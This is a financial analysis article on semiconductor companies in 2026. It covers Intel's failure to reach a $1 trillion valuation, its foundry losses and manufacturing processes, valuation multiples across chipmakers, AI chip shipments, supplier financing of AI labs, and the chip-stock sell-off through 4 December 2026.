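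Su said in November that AMD was working with suppliers to increase production. Asked whether customers would have the money and land for 3 gigawatts, she said AMD knew which data centers the GPUs would go to and had good information about their land and power. That makes the plan more credible than a gigawatt total alone would, though construction and financing can still cause delays.

The data center business also has to make up for a weaker PC market. Expensive memory slowed PC sales late in the quarter, and AMD is planning for the number of PCs sold worldwide to fall by at least 10% in 2027. The company would then get four-fifths of its revenue from data centers, up from less than half in the third quarter of 2025.

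## Intel and why it stayed below $1 trillion

When AMD passed $1 trillion on 21 September 2026, Intel's shares had risen more than AMD's since the start of the year. TechSpot put Intel's gain at 208%, compared with about 185% for AMD, but its market value at only $643.5 billion. Dividing each company's value by its growth gives its approximate value in January, ignoring new shares:

| | Intel | AMD |
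|---|---|---|
| Value on 21 September 2026 | $643.5 billion | $1 trillion |
| Rise since the start of the year | 208% | 185% |
| Implied value at the start of the year | $209 billion | $351 billion |
| September value with the other company's percentage rise | $595 billion | $1.08 trillion |

Intel needed to rise nearly 380% from its starting market value to reach $1 trillion. Its actual percentage gain was smaller, but would have taken a company with AMD's starting value past that mark.

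Intel was probably worth even less in January, because it had not yet issued the new shares it sold in August. It priced them at $95 each, according to dpa-AFX's *Intel Prices $20 Bln Stock Offering At $95/shr* (2026), and eventually raised $23 billion, which implies about 240 million shares. The September figure may also be too high, because it implies about 5.7 billion shares, while numbers in MarketWatch's *Why Intel's stock is sinking toward its worst day in decades* (2026) imply about 5.2 billion. Using the lower count, Intel was worth about $590 billion on 21 September.

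Intel came closest to $1 trillion in late June. *Micron, Intel, and AMD soared last quarter, adding more than $2 trillion* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that Intel's shares had risen 216% in three months, adding about $480 billion to its market value. That implies a total value of about $700 billion.

### Delays in Intel's factories

Intel once had the world's most advanced chip factories, but it lost its lead to TSMC in the late 2010s. It planned to sell chips from its 10-nanometer process in 2016 but did not make them in large numbers until 2019. TSMC began mass production with a comparable process, which it called 7-nanometer, in 2018.

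Intel had tried to fit about 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in a single generation. Its machines could not print such fine patterns in one pass, so they printed some layers in several passes, and a small misalignment in any pass could ruin a chip. Extreme ultraviolet machines can print these patterns in one pass, and TSMC started using them in mass production in 2019, four years before Intel. Intel's next process was also late. In July 2020 the company said the yield of that process was about a year behind plan, and Intel's shares fell 16% in a day.

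The delays helped competitors that had no factories. In 2019 AMD moved its server CPUs to TSMC's 7-nanometer process and offered up to 64 cores, while Intel's mainstream server CPUs had 28. Intel did not release its first 10-nanometer server CPUs until April 2021. It later ordered the main dies of some of its PC processors from TSMC, while still paying for its own factories.

### Server CPUs lost to AMD

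The research firm Mercury Research estimates how many server CPUs Intel and AMD sell. AMD's share grew from almost nothing to more than a quarter:

| Quarter | AMD's share of units |
|---|---|
| October–December 2017 | 0.8% |
| October–December 2019 | 4.5% |
| October–December 2021 | 10.7% |
| October–December 2023 | 23.1% |
| January–March 2025 | 27.2% |

Intel had nearly all the rest. AMD's share by revenue was already 39.4% in early 2025, because it sold more of the expensive models. These figures exclude CPUs that Amazon and Google design for their own data centers, so Intel's share of all server CPUs was even smaller.

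AMD was still gaining on Intel in 2026. Its sales of server CPUs more than doubled in the year to the third quarter, while revenue at Intel's data center division rose 78%. That division also sells custom chips, and sales of those grew faster than sales of its CPUs.

The lost sales help explain why Intel was worth so little in January. Intel reported revenue of $52.9 billion for 2025, the same as in 2024 and a third less than in 2021, although part of that drop came from selling businesses. It also had a small net loss.

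### AI accelerators with few buyers

Intel missed most of the early growth in AI accelerators. It bought the AI chip company Nervana in 2016 but dropped Nervana's designs after buying a second AI chip company, Habana Labs, for about $2 billion in 2019. Habana's accelerator, Gaudi, became Intel's main alternative to Nvidia's GPUs.

Intel hoped to sell $500 million of Gaudi accelerators in 2024 but said in October that it would miss that target, partly because the software was hard to use. Nvidia's data center business brought in $30.8 billion in the quarter that ended that month. In January 2025 Intel gave up plans to sell Gaudi's successor, Falcon Shores, and kept it as an internal test chip. Customers who had adapted their software to Gaudi could not be sure Intel would keep building on the same design.

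Its next attempt is an inference GPU called the D-Series, formerly Crescent Island. Instead of HBM, the GPU is designed to use a type of memory common in phones and laptops, which is cheaper and avoids the HBM shortage but is slower. Intel has demonstrated software support for one of Meta's AI models on the D-Series, according to *Intel’s Q3’26 financial results* (Blackwood, 2026). In October 2026 the product was still described as upcoming.

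Intel has done better with custom chips for large customers. An Intel executive said on 1 December that this business had grown to more than $5 billion a year, from $200 million when Lip-Bu Tan became chief executive in March 2025 (Moadel, 2026, *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High*). Not all of these chips are AI accelerators, and Broadcom's AI chip sales are more than ten times as large.

### The foundry's losses

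In 2024 Intel began to report its factories as a separate business, Intel Foundry, which has lost money in every quarter since. LaPedus, in *Intel Posts Results, Losses Mount For Foundry Unit*, counted $28 billion of losses by June 2026. Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, reported a loss of $1.9 billion for the latest quarter.

| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
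|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry revenue | $5.4 billion | $5.8 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Operating loss | $2.4 billion | $2.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | 44 cents | 36 cents | 28 cents |

Most of this revenue comes from Intel's own product divisions, which pay the foundry to make their chips. In the latest quarter, Intel subtracted $6.3 billion of internal sales from its total revenue (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*). That leaves only about $0.4 billion of foundry revenue from outside customers. The foundry's loss therefore depends partly on the prices Intel sets for its own divisions. Higher prices would reduce the foundry's loss and the product divisions' profit by the same amount, leaving Intel's overall result unchanged.

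Outside customers would bring in new money to help pay for the factories. If each extra dollar of outside sales cost 40 cents in materials and other direct expenses, the foundry would need about $3.2 billion more in outside sales per quarter to break even ($1.9 billion ÷ 0.6). That is about eight times its current outside sales. TSMC has a large advantage because it spreads the cost of each new process over many customers.

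### The recovery of 2026

AI agents need CPUs as well as accelerators, and Intel is still the largest maker of server CPUs by units. Its data center revenue grew 78% to $7.3 billion in the third quarter, its strongest growth in 15 years, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026).

The table combines figures from Blackwood with those from Intel's earlier releases, including its first-quarter report (Intel, 2026). Adjusted profit leaves out certain costs and gains, such as stock-based pay.

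| | Revenue | Change from a year earlier | Net profit per share | Adjusted profit per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $13.7 billion | –4% | –$0.12 | $0.15 |
| January–March 2026 | $13.6 billion | +7% | –$0.73 | $0.29 |
| April–June 2026 | $16.1 billion | +25% | –$2.16 | $0.42 |
| July–September 2026 | $16.5 billion | +21% | $0.60 | $0.52 |
| Forecast, October–December 2026 | $15–16 billion | about +13% | $0.10 | $0.25 |

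Intel's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $11.4 billion, according to Europa Press' *Intel se desploma hasta un 30% tras perder 11.441 millones de dólares* (2026). Much of the second-quarter loss probably came from the accounting for shares that Intel had set aside for the US government. The cost of handing over those shares rose as the share price tripled, although Intel paid no cash. Adjusted profit is a better guide to the chip business, and it more than doubled in a year.

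Intel's gross margin rose from 38% to 43% in the year to the third quarter. That is still 11 percentage points below AMD's and 23 below TSMC's. Intel pays for both chip design, as AMD does, and factories, as TSMC does.

Supply also limits Intel's recovery. Chief financial officer David Zinsner expects the company's inventory of server chips to be nearly gone in the first quarter of 2027, while new capacity will not arrive until late that year, according to Moadel. AMD faces supply limits too, because it depends on scarce capacity at TSMC.

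### The 18A and 14A processes

Intel wants to catch up with TSMC through 18A, which it began using for PC processors in 2025, and its successor, 14A.

18A changes both the transistors and the wiring. A transistor is a switch in which a part called the gate controls the current through a narrow channel. In Intel's older processes the gate covers three sides of the channel, while in 18A it surrounds the channel, so less current leaks when the switch is off. 18A also moves the power wires to the back of the chip, which leaves more room on the front for wires that carry data. TSMC's 2-nanometer process has similar transistors but keeps its power wires on the front.

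A chipmaker needs low defect rates and low costs as well as good designs. Intel has cut the cost of its 18A manufacturing process by 40%, according to Hsiao, though some products have benefited more than others. Tan told analysts in October that he was increasingly confident that outside customers would want 18A-P, an improved version.

14A matters more for the foundry business, because Intel is developing it with outside customers from the start. In October, Intel released version 0.9 of the 14A design kit, the rules and models engineers need to design chips for the process. Customers can do much of their design work with version 0.9 but usually wait for version 1.0 before finalizing a product. Intel warned in July 2025 that it might pause or abandon 14A if it found no major outside customer. Developing the process without one would mean spending billions on factories that Intel's own products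 might not fill.

### The US government and Nvidia as shareholders

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of Intel, buying 433 million shares at $20.47 each for a total of $8.9 billion. The money came from grants it had already awarded Intel but not yet paid, so Intel's shareholders gave up that stake for money they had expected the company to receive without giving up any shares. In return, Intel was freed from some of the grants' conditions. The government can also buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gives up majority control of its foundry, which discourages Intel from selling the factories.

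Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to invest $5 billion in Intel at $23.28 a share and completed the purchase in December. Intel is also working with Nvidia to design PC processors that include Nvidia graphics and server CPUs that connect to Nvidia's GPUs through NVLink. The agreement did not commit Nvidia to using Intel's factories.

At the share price of 4 December 2026, the government's stake was worth about $26 billion and Nvidia's about $13 billion. Both investments gave Intel cash and made a collapse less likely. But the government invested because it wanted an American source of advanced chips, and Nvidia because it wanted CPUs to sell with its GPUs, so the investments were not evidence that Intel's factories could compete.

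### Signed agreements and reported talks

Evidence of outside demand for Intel's factories ranges from public agreements to anonymous reports:

| Customer | Work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense | Secure chip production, up to $3 billion | Government award, 2024 |
| Microsoft | A chip on 18A | Both companies announced it in 2024, without a volume |
| Amazon | An AI network chip on 18A | Joint announcement in 2024, no published volume |
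| Terafab | Intel supplies process technology | Project under way since April 2026 |
| Apple | Simpler Mac and iPad processors on 18A-P | Report by the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo, November 2025 |
| Nvidia | Chips on 18A | Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had tested the process and stopped |
| Tesla | AI chips in Intel's factories | Press reports of early talks, December 2026 |

According to the newest reports, Tesla might use Intel's plants if Terafab, the factory Elon Musk's companies plan to build, falls behind. The project is already late. ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, will deliver equipment in early 2027 instead of by the end of 2026, according to 中财网's *马斯克AI芯片计划遇阻 特斯拉或让英特尔代工* (2026). Musk aims for mass production in the third quarter of 2028 and has called that schedule very aggressive.

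Terafab's engineers have started receiving technical data on 14A, and Intel's staff are helping them choose equipment, according to 东方财富网's *特斯拉与英特尔据报洽谈AI芯片制造合作 Terafab还曾接触台积电和ASML* (2026). This makes a manufacturing deal more plausible, because Tesla could design a chip for 14A and make it in either company's factory. But Tesla and Intel have not signed an agreement, and Tesla already has a large contract with Samsung.

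Tan has said that Intel will not disclose details about its foundry customers, so it may have signed contracts that investors don't know about. Politicians' announcements of new customers are weaker evidence than a contract, partly because the US government owns a tenth of Intel and gains when its shares rise. The best public measure is foundry revenue from outside customers, which is still tiny at about $0.4 billion a quarter.

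### The fall after the third-quarter results

Intel reported its third-quarter results on 29 October. The next day its shares fell almost 29% to $65.76, their worst day since 1974, according to TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026).

The results were better than analysts had expected, but the forecast for the fourth quarter was worse. Intel forecast revenue of $15–16 billion, while analysts had expected $17.1 billion, according to MarketWatch. The main cause was the PC market, which still provides about half of Intel's revenue and has suffered from expensive memory. Intel expects the number of PCs sold to fall by about 12% in 2026 and another 10% in 2027.

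Intel expects its PC chip revenue to fall by more than 20% from one quarter to the next, according to *英特尔盘中暴跌 30% ，市值蒸发近万亿人民币* (李, 2026). That would be a drop of at least $1.6 billion from $8.1 billion. Total revenue would fall by only about $1 billion at the midpoint of Intel's forecast, so its other businesses should still grow. An explosion that killed two workers at its factory in Kiryat Gat, Israel, will also cost Intel about $300 million in revenue in the quarter.

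At midday on 4 December, Intel's shares stood at $59.70, according to International Business Times' *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (2026). With 5.2 billion shares, the company was worth about $310 billion, roughly half its value on 21 September. Its percentage gain for the year had also fallen behind AMD's. Moadel reported on 2 December that Intel was up 62% and AMD 115%.

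### Was Intel undervalued?

The case for valuing Intel more highly rests on its factories. Intel is the only American company that develops its own processes for the most advanced logic chips. TSMC can't meet demand for its newest processes, and most of its plants are in Taiwan. If production there stopped, Intel's factories would become far more valuable, but its current profits don't reflect that.

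Intel's packaging business could win customers sooner than its wafer business. It can package dies made by TSMC, so customers don't have to redesign them for an Intel process. MarketWatch reports that Wall Street sees packaging as one of the more promising parts of the foundry. Optimists can also point out that the October fall came from PCs, not servers or the foundry. Investors wanted to buy $100 billion of shares in Intel's August sale, according to a report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Intel raises $19.7 billion to help fund future projects*.

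Skeptics reply that the share price already reflected much of this success. On 21 September, Intel's shares cost about 55 times its annual adjusted profit per share, even assuming every quarter matched the third. The forecast for the next quarter was less than half the third-quarter profit. Investors who bought at $95 in August had lost 37% by 4 December.

By a rough calculation, Intel's profits were far too low to support a $1 trillion valuation. At 25 times yearly profit, a company needs to earn $40 billion a year to be worth that much. Intel's adjusted profit of $2.8 billion in the third quarter comes to about $11 billion a year. Ending the foundry's losses would add $7.6 billion before tax, for a total of about $19 billion, which would make Intel worth about $470 billion at the same multiple. To reach $1 trillion, it would also need a large, profitable business with outside customers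 or far higher CPU profits.

Intel's factories need more money. The company plans to spend about $20 billion on capital investment in 2026 and much more in 2027, and it does not expect positive cash flow in 2026, according to 李. The 2026 spending is about a third of Intel's revenue, the same share as at TSMC, but TSMC spends three times as much in dollars and pays for it out of much larger profits.

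Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expect Intel to keep losing market share through 2027, and say this makes the long-term case for the company hard to support even if Intel announces foundry customers. Morgan Stanley expects the server CPUs of AMD, Nvidia, Amazon and Google all to grow much faster than Intel's in 2027.

The skeptics were right about the September price, which left little room for a weak PC market. The foundry's value is harder to judge because its most important process is not yet in mass production. Even if Tesla signed a contract for 14A chips soon, Intel would probably not earn much from it before 2028.

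## How the valuations compared and what the autumn fall showed

On 21 September 2026 AMD's shares cost about 41 times the profit analysts expected over the next 12 months, while Nvidia's cost only 16.3 times, according to KSL. Dividing each company's market value by its forward multiple gives the expected profit:

| | Nvidia | AMD | Nvidia compared with AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market value, 21 September 2026 | $5.48 trillion | $1.00 trillion | 5.5 times |
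| Forward multiple | 16.3 | 41 | 0.4 times |
| Expected profit over 12 months | $336 billion | $24 billion | 14 times |

At Nvidia's multiple, AMD would have been worth about $400 billion.

### What a high multiple assumes

AMD's expected profit would have to rise to about $61 billion, 2.5 times the September figure, to bring its multiple down to 16.3 at an unchanged share price. Investors who paid 41 times expected profit were counting on growth well beyond the next 12 months.

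A simple formula shows how much growth a multiple implies. Suppose a company pays out all its profit, the profit grows at the same rate forever, and investors want a return of 10% a year:

forward multiple = 1 ÷ (required return – growth rate)

A multiple of 16.3 then implies growth of 3.9% a year, and a multiple of 41 implies 7.6%. No real company grows this steadily. Nvidia forecasts revenue growth of 75% for its next fiscal year, so its low multiple suggests that investors expected profits to level off or fall soon afterward.

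The formula also shows that shares with higher multiples lose more when investors lower their growth estimates. If the estimate falls by one percentage point, the multiple of 41 drops to 29 and the shares lose 29%, while the multiple of 16.3 drops to 14 and the shares lose 14%.

AMD's multiple was not high by its own standards, since its ten-year average is 44, according to KSL. But that average only weakly justifies the price, because AMD's small profits early in the decade pushed it up. A company worth $1 trillion also has less room to grow than one worth a tenth as much.

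### Seven companies on one measure

The table divides each company's market value by four times its latest quarterly profit, so unlike forward multiples, the ratios don't depend on analysts' forecasts. The values are from 21 September 2026, except TSMC's, from 8 October. Most of the results came out after those dates, so the last column shows what investors were paying for profits the companies were still earning or had yet to report.

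| Company | Market value | Latest quarterly revenue | Latest quarterly profit | Value divided by yearly profit at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $5.48 trillion | $115.8 billion | $65.3 billion | 21 |
| TSMC | $2.1 trillion | $46.7 billion | $24 billion | 22 |
| Broadcom | $1.73 trillion | $29.6 billion | $13.1 billion | 33 |
| Micron | $1.18 trillion | about $45 billion (DRAM only, estimate) | – | – |
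| Samsung | $1.17 trillion | $147 billion | $81 billion (operating) | 4 |
| AMD | $1.00 trillion | $13.4 billion | $2.4 billion | 104 |
| SK hynix | $0.98 trillion | $79 billion | $63 billion (operating) | 4 |

AMD's valuation falls from 104 times yearly profit to about 70 using its adjusted profit, which excludes the charge for its customers' share rights. The figures for Samsung and SK hynix use operating profit, which is before tax. If tax took a quarter of that profit, both companies would be valued at about 5 times yearly after-tax profit, still less than a quarter of Nvidia's figure.

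The memory makers look cheap because investors don't expect their profits to last. If memory prices halved while shipments and costs stayed the same, SK hynix's yearly profit would fall so far that the same market value would be more than 10 times profit, up from 4. In a glut like that of 2023, the company would make a loss and the ratio would be meaningless. A memory maker's ratio of market value to profit is therefore often lowest near the top of a boom, when profit peaks and investors already expect it to fall. The ratio can be very high in a slump, just before profits recover.

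Whether 4 or 5 times yearly profit was too low a price depends on how long the shortage lasts. If SK hynix kept earning $63 billion a quarter before tax until 2030, as its forecast of a long shortage might suggest, its pre-tax profits would add up to its September market value in about four years, so a buyer at that price needed only part of the boom to last.

Investors apparently paid more for Micron than for SK hynix relative to sales. Micron was valued at about 6.6 times its annualized DRAM sales, compared with 4.4 times for SK hynix, though these ratios leave out both companies' NAND flash sales. Micron's long-standing Nasdaq listing may explain part of the gap.

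### Computing power by chip designer

Revenue rises when a company sells more chips or charges more for each one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* separates the two by estimating how much computing power each designer ships. It uses Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024, as its unit. A chip that can perform 2.3 times as many 8-bit calculations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

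Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* uses the same unit for shipments in the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped, October–December 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

Nvidia shipped 13 times as much computing power as AMD, and its latest data center revenue was almost 13 times as high. Its expected profit in September was 14 times AMD's, but its market value was only 5.5 times as high. AMD's accelerator sales to date can't explain its valuation. AMD's investors were paying for server CPUs, which the computing power estimates leave out, and for accelerators it had not yet delivered.

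Shipments of Google's TPUs, which Broadcom supplies, have grown quickly since then. Somala and You (2026) estimate in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second. The total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips are also faster.

That doubling doesn't necessarily mean TPUs are taking business from Nvidia. Juniewicz and You (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimate that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the quarterly total would have risen from 4.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to about 9 million in the third quarter of 2026. Google's two million would be 22% of that, the same share it had at the end of 2025. TPU shipments had been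 roughly flat for half a year, so the jump may only have restored Google's earlier share.

These comparisons are rough. Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals usually span a factor of about two, and it is most confident about Nvidia and least about Amazon. Theoretical peak speed also doesn't account for memory bandwidth or software, which often determine how fast a model runs.

The estimates show that accelerator makers are delivering far more computing power each year, while DRAM revenue has grown almost entirely through higher prices. A return to normal prices would therefore hurt the memory makers much more than the accelerator makers.

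### The same few buyers

The seven companies sell different products, but much of their revenue comes from the same customers. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

| Buyer | Nvidia | AMD accelerators | Custom accelerators from Broadcom |
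|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | – | TPUs |
| Meta | Yes | Up to 6 gigawatts planned | 3 gigawatts planned |
| Microsoft | Yes | First Helios racks | – |
| Oracle | Yes | First Helios racks | – |
| OpenAI | Yes | Up to 6 gigawatts planned | Jalapeno |
| Anthropic | Yes | First Helios racks | TPUs |

Some of these companies rent chips from others on the list. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their computing power from hyperscalers and other cloud companies. OpenAI relies mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic on Google and Amazon.

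TSMC and the three memory makers supply parts for the accelerators in all three columns. An investor who owns shares in Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD, TSMC and SK hynix is therefore less diversified than five companies in three countries would suggest. If a hyperscaler moves an order from Nvidia to Broadcom, Nvidia loses sales to Broadcom, but TSMC's sales may hardly change. If the hyperscaler cancels the order instead, Nvidia and its suppliers all lose sales.

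If customers canceled $10 billion of systems, Nvidia would lose about $7.5 billion of gross profit at its latest gross margin, and its suppliers would lose up to $2.5 billion of sales. The suppliers might lose less at first, because Nvidia's purchase commitments could require it to buy the parts anyway.

### Do the suppliers inflate demand?

Some chipmakers also help their customers pay. Nvidia held $101 billion of equity in AI startups and neoclouds, by one August estimate, and Broadcom has guaranteed up to $72 billion of Anthropic's lease payments. Broadcom's financing program with Apollo and Blackstone is meant for OpenAI as well as Anthropic, according to CRN. AMD gives OpenAI and Meta the right to buy its shares for almost nothing.

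Critics argue that this support reinforces itself. It lets an AI company order more chips than it could otherwise afford, and those orders raise the chipmaker's revenue, forecasts and share price. The higher share price makes AMD's share rights more valuable to its customers and helps every chipmaker raise money for the next deal. The same links would make a fall worse, because the suppliers would lose orders and bear part of their customers' losses at the same time.

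The hyperscalers' purchases are again the best counterevidence, since they don't depend on this help. At the latest rate, hyperscalers pay Nvidia about $240 billion a year, more than twice the value of all the stakes Nvidia had built up by August. That figure is actual capital spending rather than announced budgets, which can change. It excludes what the hyperscalers spent on Broadcom's and AMD's chips, on buildings and on power.

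The companies that receive the support still spend little compared with the chipmakers' sales. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia's and AMD's data center businesses and Broadcom's AI chips together brought in about $133 billion in their latest quarters. Even if Anthropic had spent all of its $10 billion on their chips, and the suppliers had paid for all of it, that would account for less than 8% of those sales.

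The reply is convincing about the suppliers' money but does not remove the risk from OpenAI and Anthropic. Hyperscalers buy many of their chips to rent to these two companies. If either could not pay its bills, a hyperscaler would take the first loss and then order fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that much of the world's AI computing power went to other users in 2025, so the hyperscalers have other uses for their chips. But OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If those rates continued, OpenAI's share would grow by about a third every year.

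So the larger danger is that AI companies will earn too little from their users, whoever finances their chips. Supplier financing adds to it mainly by shifting some of the losses to Nvidia and Broadcom.

### The SOX in 2026

The PHLX Semiconductor Index (SOX) more than doubled in less than six months to a record on 22 June 2026, then lost over a third of its value. The closing levels come from *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026) and *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026).

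| Date | SOX at the close | Gain since the start of the year | Below the June record |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7,083 | – | – |
| 22 June 2026 | 14,635 | 107% | – |
| 30 September 2026 | 12,629 | 78% | 13.7% |
| 30 October 2026 | 10,689 | 51% | 27.0% |
| 30 November 2026 | 9,439 | 33% | 35.5% |
| 4 December 2026 | 9,362 | 32% | 36.0% |

The SOX index lost 20.6% in July, when investors were worried about AI spending, oil prices and interest rates. The rally that took AMD past $1 trillion in September recovered only part of that loss. The index then fell 15.4% in October and 11.7% in November, the first time since 2008 that it had lost more than 10% in two consecutive months.

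Someone who bought the index at the start of the year was still well ahead on 4 December, but someone who bought at the June record had lost 36%. That buyer needed a 56% gain to break even, because each dollar invested had shrunk to 64 cents.

November was much more turbulent than its monthly total suggests. The SOX lost 12.3% on 5 November, 10.7% on 20 November and 7.9% on 24 November. Those three falls together would have cut it by 28%, so it gained about 22% over the rest of the month. AMD fell 13.5% on 5 November and was up 13% the next morning, according to EconoTimes' *Philadelphia Semiconductor Index Outpaces U.S. Stocks With 6.8% Gain* (2026). Analysts' estimates of long-term profits can't have changed that much overnight. Investors were probably reconsidering what multiple to pay, or selling because they had bought with borrowed money.

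The comparison with 2008 has limits. The SOX fell by more than 10% in each of three consecutive months that year, from 352.82 to 198.24, a loss of 44%. As Ehsan points out, such a run measures only prices, not earnings or the economy. In the autumn of 2026, Nvidia, TSMC and SK hynix were still reporting rapid growth in sales and profit.

Falling multiples therefore account for most of the losses so far. Nvidia's shares ended November at $152.55. With about 24 billion shares, the company was worth roughly $3.7 trillion, a third less than on 21 September. If analysts still expected $336 billion of profit, its forward multiple would have dropped from 16.3 to 11. Nvidia had raised its sales forecast in the meantime, so the true multiple may have been even lower. Either the shares had become cheap or investors had begun to doubt the profits that analysts were forecasting.

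### Nvidia's November and Broadcom's

Nvidia's shares fell 25.5% in November, their worst month since April 2022. Broadcom's fell only 0.6%.

Nvidia had its own problems, including the sudden change of chief executive, a lower margin forecast and the SEC's accounting inquiry. The 14% fall on 20 November, the day of the report on that inquiry, accounts for about half of the month's loss.

A move from GPUs to custom chips is a less convincing explanation for the gap, because Marvell also designs custom accelerators and its shares fell 26.2%, slightly more than Nvidia's. Doubts about AI spending don't explain it well either. Broadcom depends heavily on Anthropic and OpenAI, so those doubts should have hurt its shares at least as much as Nvidia's.

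Timing probably helped Broadcom. Its next results were due on 9 December, so it had no new figures in November to disappoint investors. Its shares had also already fallen 13% after its September results, according to Ehsan, and roughly another tenth between 21 September and the end of October. Its large software business may have reassured some investors too, although it had not prevented those earlier falls.

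Nvidia's problems can explain only part of the fall in chip shares. The VanEck Semiconductor ETF, which had about 17% of its money in Nvidia in early December, lost 14.0% in November, and Nvidia's own fall accounts for roughly 5 percentage points of that loss. The iShares Semiconductor ETF, with about 6% in Nvidia, lost 12.3%, of which Nvidia accounts for roughly 2 points. The remaining 9 or 10 points in each fund came from other chip shares.

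### The rebound and the fall of 4 December

On December 1, 62 chip shares gained more than $500 billion in total, with Nvidia and Broadcom contributing about $100 billion each, according to 中财网's *英伟达与博通强势领涨 芯片股一日增5000亿市值* (2026). It was the strongest start to a December in almost 30 years. The article warns that the index made a similar jump on the first trading day of December 1997, then lost 14% by the end of that year.

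The SOX closed above 10,000 on 3 December and fell 6.4% the next day. Ehsan cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, nearly unchanged from two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target. Nvidia announced that its quarterly report would be late and that it would file it by 9 December.

This time, Nvidia and Broadcom fell together. 每经网's *美股半导体板块集体重挫 SOX指数跌7% 英伟达、AMD、博通、英特尔跌幅均超过8%* (2026) gives the losses during trading:

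| Company | Fall during trading on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AMD | 9.0% |
| Broadcom | 8.6% |
| Nvidia | 8.5% |
| Intel | 8.2% |
| SK hynix (US-listed shares) | 8.1% |
| Micron | 6.9% |
| TSMC | 4.5% |

Nvidia's late filing might explain its own fall, but it has little to do with Broadcom's or Intel's. OpenAI's revenue is a better explanation for a fall across the group, since AMD, Broadcom and Nvidia all supply OpenAI, and the others make parts for them or sell to the same data centers. TSMC fell about half as much as most of the others. It also makes chips for phones, and its production lines are so short of capacity that other customers could use some of what canceled orders would free up.

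One day's fall is weak evidence that news from OpenAI caused it, and prices had moved just as sharply in November without such news. The SOX also ended the week up 1.9%.

### Who was still above $1 trillion

Nvidia, TSMC and Broadcom were still worth more than $1 trillion at the close of 4 December 2026, but AMD was not. The table shows each company's latest dated value and how far it would have to fall to drop below $1 trillion.

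| Company | Latest dated value | Fall needed to drop below $1 trillion | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $3.7 trillion, 30 November | 73% | Above |
| TSMC | $2.1 trillion, 8 October | 52% | Above |
| Broadcom | $1.58 trillion, 30 November | 37% | Above |
| Samsung | $1.17 trillion, 21 September | 15% | Uncertain |
| Micron | $1.18 trillion, 21 September | 15% | Probably below |
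| SK hynix | $0.97–0.99 trillion, 21 September | Already below | Probably below |
| AMD | $0.76 trillion, about 1 December | Already below | Below |

Broadcom's value is its share price of $324.30 on 30 November multiplied by about 4.87 billion shares. The share count comes from dividing net income of $9.31 billion by earnings of $1.91 per share, both of which Value The Markets reported for the quarter to May. Broadcom's 7.8% loss on 4 December was much smaller than the 37% fall needed to bring its value down to $1 trillion.

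AMD has about 1.63 billion shares, so it is worth $1 trillion at a share price of about $613. On 13 November its shares traded at about $524, which valued it at roughly $855 billion. By the start of December its gain for the year had shrunk from 185% to 115%, which implies a value of about $755 billion. If AMD matched the SOX on 2 and 3 December and then fell 8.0% on 4 December, it ended that day at about $700 billion, 30% below its value on 21 September.

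Micron would have stayed above $1 trillion only if it had fallen much less than the SOX index, which dropped 26% between the end of September and 4 December. A similar fall would have left Micron at about $0.87 trillion.

It is harder to tell whether the Korean companies were above $1 trillion in late October, because Seoul's share prices don't always follow New York's. The won also strengthened by about 4% between 21 September and late October. At an unchanged share price, this would have lifted SK hynix to just above $1 trillion, but a fall of a few percent in its shares would have put it back below. At the late October exchange rate, Samsung's common shares could have fallen 18% from their September price before the company dropped below $1 trillion.
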